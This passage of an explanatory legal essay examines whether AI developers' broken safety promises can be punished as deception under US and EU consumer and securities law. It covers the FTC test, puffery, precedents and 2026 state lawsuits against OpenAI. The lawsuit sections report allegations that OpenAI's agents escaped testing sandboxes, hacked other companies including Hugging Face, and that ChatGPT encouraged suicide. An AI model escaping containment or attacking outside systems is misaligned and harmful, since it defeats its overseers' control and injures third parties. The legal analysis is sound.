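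The Seoul summit had less influence on the AI Act. EU negotiators had agreed on the act's main terms by December 2023, before the summit, so its duties for models with systemic risk cannot have come from Seoul. The code of practice came after the summit, and the act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up such codes. Lawmakers have also begun to borrow from one another's legal texts. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed letting developers meet one of its requirements partly by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules under the AI Act's article on codes of practice.

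None of the three state laws includes the firmest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Under those laws, a developer has to keep that promise only if it chooses to include it in its framework. The EU code comes closer, because a signatory must decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead, and the Commission can challenge that decision.

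## Can a broken safety promise be punished as deception?

American and European consumer law can penalise a company for breaking a safety promise that no statute required it to make, if the promise was specific and likely to influence customers. State governments sued OpenAI partly on this basis in 2026, but no court is known to have ruled on their claims.

### The American test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company must have made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

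Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, advertises its model with the sentence "we take safety seriously" and writes in its safety framework, "we will not deploy a model above this threshold without these safeguards". Marlow then releases a model above the threshold with half of the safeguards missing.

| Element | "We take safety seriously" | "We will not deploy above this threshold without these safeguards" |
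|---|---|---|
| Representation | Contains almost nothing that a record could contradict | States a rule that Marlow's test results and release records could show it broke |
| Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Unlikely by itself, because buyers expect companies to praise themselves | Likely, if customers come across the promise and no exception covers the release |
| Material | Hard to show | Presumed, because the claim is explicit, but Marlow can try to rebut this |

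Marlow's best defence is probably that the promise was not material to its customers. Most of them may use the model to draft letters and may never have opened the framework. If the threshold concerns biological weapons, the likely victims are other people, so customers have little selfish reason to choose a different product. A promise to screen out dangerous medical advice would be easier to enforce, because it protects the customers themselves.

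A broken promise is also not always a false statement, since Marlow may have meant it and later changed its mind. The case is stronger if Marlow leaves the sentence on its website after the release, because it is telling customers that it follows a rule it has abandoned. The FTC has often used similar reasoning against companies that departed from their privacy policies. A company that openly withdraws a promise first, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, is much harder to accuse of deceiving people about its current policy.

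Unclear wording may not protect a company from a deception charge. Under the FTC's policy statement, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Unlike SB 53, Section 5 has no exception for reasonable misstatements made in good faith. Fortune reported that OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. That admission could hurt OpenAI in a deception case if the FTC could show that ordinary customers had read the ambiguous clause.

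### Why vague praise is safe

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and generally refuse to punish it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Nobody can prove such a claim true or false, and a reasonable buyer doesn't rely on it. Without this rule, judges would have to decide how much a company must do about safety before it may say it takes safety seriously.

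The rule gives Marlow's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording, because the vague sentence can improve the company's reputation somewhat without legal risk.

Context can make general language riskier. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola over statements that presented the company as sustainable, and in 2024 the District of Columbia's highest court allowed the case to proceed. The judges thought aspirational statements could mislead consumers when taken together, although they did not decide that Coca-Cola's had. Marlow's vague sentence would be less safe beside a claim that the company tests every model for two months, because readers would take the testing as evidence that Marlow is serious.

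### When a company says it follows a voluntary code

The closest precedent for enforcing something like the Seoul commitments is a case the FTC brought against Google in 2011. Google had said that it followed the US-EU Safe Harbor principles, a voluntary scheme in which American companies promised to protect Europeans' personal data. It then used information from people's Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. The FTC alleged that Google had not given users the notice and choice that the principles called for, and that its claim to follow them was therefore false.

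Google settled without admitting it had broken the law. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. But the settlement order barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes and required regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of breaking the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The charges included misrepresenting its compliance with an advertising industry code. This time Google paid $22.5 million, again without admitting liability.

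The FTC only had to allege that Google said it followed the Safe Harbor principles and the industry code but did not, so neither had to be binding in itself. The same argument could apply to a developer that tells customers it complies with the Seoul commitments. However, governments designed the Safe Harbor with FTC enforcement in mind, and companies that joined had to certify their compliance every year. Developers that signed at Seoul did not certify theirs. If a developer signed in 2024 and has never mentioned the commitments to customers since, it has barely made a representation to them.

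### What Kasky v Nike settled

A company accused of deception may reply that it was taking part in a public debate. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including honest mistakes, but states may ban false or misleading commercial speech.

In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian campaigner, sued Nike over its defence of conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike had written to newspaper editors, university presidents and athletic directors, claiming among other things that workers received the wages required by local law and were protected from abuse. Kasky alleged that these claims were false and broke California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising.

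The California Supreme Court ruled four to three in 2002 that Nike's statements were commercial speech. It reasoned that Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations, to an audience that included likely customers, to protect its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling and heard arguments, but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, so no court decided whether Nike's claims were true.

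In California, therefore, a company can be liable for false factual claims about its conduct even if it makes them during a political controversy. The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment permits this. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted to decide the case, thought Nike's speech deserved stronger protection because it mixed commercial and public matters.

Safety frameworks raise the same difficulty because developers write them partly for legislators and researchers, so OpenAI could argue that its framework is a contribution to policy rather than commercial speech. But Nike's letters to universities counted as commercial speech partly because universities buy a lot of sports clothing, and companies that buy AI models may likewise read a framework before choosing a supplier.

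Kasky could no longer bring such a case, because he claimed no personal loss and in 2004 California voters limited private lawsuits under the unfair competition law to people who have lost money or property. The state's Attorney General doesn't have to show such a loss, so enforcement now depends more on whether public officials want to act.

### The European rule on codes of conduct

The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices explicitly covers broken codes of conduct. A trader misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code it has undertaken to follow and three conditions are met. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational. The trader must indicate in its commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that it is bound by the code. The breach must be likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise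 have made. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is unfair whatever its effect on consumers.

The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a company's thresholds is firm, and outsiders could verify it if the thresholds are precise and the company publishes its test results. The promise to consider outside tests "as appropriate" would almost certainly not count as firm and verifiable. If Marlow advertises to French consumers that it is bound by the Seoul commitments and then launches a model above its threshold, it might break French law, even though the commitments create no legal duty. If Marlow mentions the commitments only in a letter to a minister, the rule is unlikely to apply.

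The directive also protects only consumers, so a hospital that chose Marlow because of its safety promises would usually have to rely on its contract or on other national laws. The third condition raises the same problem as materiality does in the United States.

### Investors can sue too

American investors can sue a company under Rule 10b-5, a federal securities rule. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Their case is about the price they paid for shares, so they don't have to show that the company's product harmed anyone.

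Courts draw a similar line between vague and checkable statements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed claims based on a health insurer's general statements about obeying the law, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them. The mining company Massey Energy, by contrast, had published its worker injury rates and presented itself as a leader in safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors alleged that the published rates were false. A court refused to dismiss their case in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million.

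A developer that reports how many of its models passed a safety test therefore takes more risk than one that only praises its safety culture. Investors in a privately held developer face an additional obstacle, because they generally have to prove that they relied on the false statement. In a public market, courts can presume that the share price reflected the statement, so investors don't each have to prove that they read it.

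### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint pledge with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, an internal check, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Banks use a similar arrangement, on the theory that one group will catch a failure that another missed.

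The accord contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

It is debatable whether the FTC could enforce the accord anyway. The argument in favour is that the signatories' public promises are unusually easy to check. If Marlow signed such an accord and told its customers that an outside auditor examined its controls when it had hired none, it would have made a false statement of fact, which the FTC could pursue just as it pursued Google's claim about the Safe Harbor.

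The argument against punishing a broken promise as deception is that signing an accord at the White House is not the same as making a claim to consumers, and that a promise to set up a committee may not affect what anyone buys. The accord also leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, so a company could argue that it had done enough. A successful case would still enforce very little, because Marlow could truthfully say that it had an auditor even if the auditor spent only one afternoon on the job. The FTC would also have to be willing to sue over an agreement that the president had promoted as a way for companies to police themselves.

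### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The suit also relies on Florida's consumer protection law, whose test for deception closely resembles the FTC's.

In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, partly by describing safety as core to its mission. It also alleges that OpenAI exaggerated what ChatGPT can do, failed to warn of its dangers, gave it misleadingly human characteristics, and falsely claimed that it is adequately tested for safety. OpenAI can plausibly argue that the statement about its mission is puffery. Florida has a better case over more specific marketing, such as a message assuring parents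 that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, if it can prove that ChatGPT was not safe for them.

Two other allegations concern promises that are easier to check. Florida says that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, but that the team received only 1–2%. It also says that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week, although its Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. Florida does not list either promise separately among the deceptive statements. It uses the framework mainly to support its argument that OpenAI knew about the dangers and ignored them.

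This choice makes sense if the state wants to persuade a judge that consumers were misled. A parent may well choose a chatbot because the company says it is safe for teenagers, but few parents would choose one because of how the company divides its computing power among research teams. Promises of the second kind, which are the easiest to prove false, may therefore be the hardest to prove material.

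Florida does not mention the Seoul commitments or SB 53 in its factual allegations. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, along with damages and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Florida sued, according to the Associated Press (2026).

### The October lawsuits

At least eight more states had sued OpenAI by mid-October. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in state courts that week, and quotes Iowa's attorney general accusing OpenAI of lying to Iowans. The states are suing under their consumer protection laws. Most of the reported allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.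 The states also say that OpenAI's models hacked into other companies and that the risk was foreseeable.

The states' main claim about safety is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate testing, while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. Florida used almost the same wording in June, which suggests the states drew on its complaint. "Adequate" is vague but easier to test than "serious", since a court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what its staff did. The claim, as reported, does not depend on a safety framework, an international pledge or SB 53.

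OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing its models' misconduct and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations might date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous.

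### California's lawsuit

California's case comes closest to punishing a developer for false statements about how it controls its models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes that they could not escape. The state says these assurances were misleading, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were already escaping.

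These are factual claims that can be checked against logs and employees' messages. If OpenAI described its testing as closely supervised while knowing that nobody was watching some of the agents, it would struggle to dismiss the statement as puffery. OpenAI may have a better defence on materiality, because the design of an internal test does not obviously affect a person who pays for ChatGPT. But the state can reply that OpenAI's customers also use the internet, and that some of them run computer systems its agents could attack.

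California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not identify those policies or mention the Seoul commitments or SB 53. The state makes two legal claims, one for public nuisance and one for unfair competition under the law that Kasky used against Nike. That law also covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could use it to raise a breach of SB 53, but neither claim depends on such a breach.

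OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General. California, however, accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

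Some of the case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state says OpenAI told it about more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The worry that liability makes companies publish less applies here too, but OpenAI cannot easily stay silent about an attack when the victim already knows about it.

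### The FTC and other investigations

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents through civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. An investigation is not an accusation, and the FTC has not publicly tied this one to a particular framework or pledge.

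The FTC could eventually bring a case without relying on any promise, because Section 5 also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. A developer's careless testing could meet this test if the FTC showed that it caused such harm.

A group of 15 state attorneys general has separately warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Their letter is not a lawsuit, but its demand to stop resembles the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy.

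| Action | Safety framework | International pledge | SB 53 | Marketing and general safety claims | Latest known stage, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | Supporting evidence | Not cited in the factual allegations | Not cited in the factual allegations | Main basis of the deception count | Filed, no known ruling |
| Eight states, October | None reported | None reported | None reported | Main basis, with claims about safety testing | Filed, no known ruling |
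| California, November | Breach of unnamed internal policies alleged | Not cited in the introduction | Not the basis of either legal claim | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing | Filed, no known ruling |
| FTC | None announced | None announced | Does not apply, as a state law | Potential risks to consumers | Investigation, no known charges |

### What could a court order?

The penalties in these cases could be much larger than the amount per violation suggests. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the maximum penalty for breaking a framework under SB 53 is $1 million. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each of OpenAI's two named companies, the total would be only $400,000. But judges can count each time a company communicated a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million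 against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer could therefore owe far more for a misleading sentence that reached a million customers than for breaking a clause in its framework.

Courts can also order a company to change what it does. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its business practices. An order that required secure testing would bind OpenAI even if it removed the relevant promises from its framework.

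Such an order might still not settle whether a broken safety promise can be punished as deception. The states have combined their deception claims with claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, negligent or a public nuisance, and most of those do not require a false statement. A judge could rule against OpenAI for running dangerous tests without deciding whether it misled anyone about them. The parties could also settle, as Nike and Kasky did, before any court decides whether the company's statements were true.
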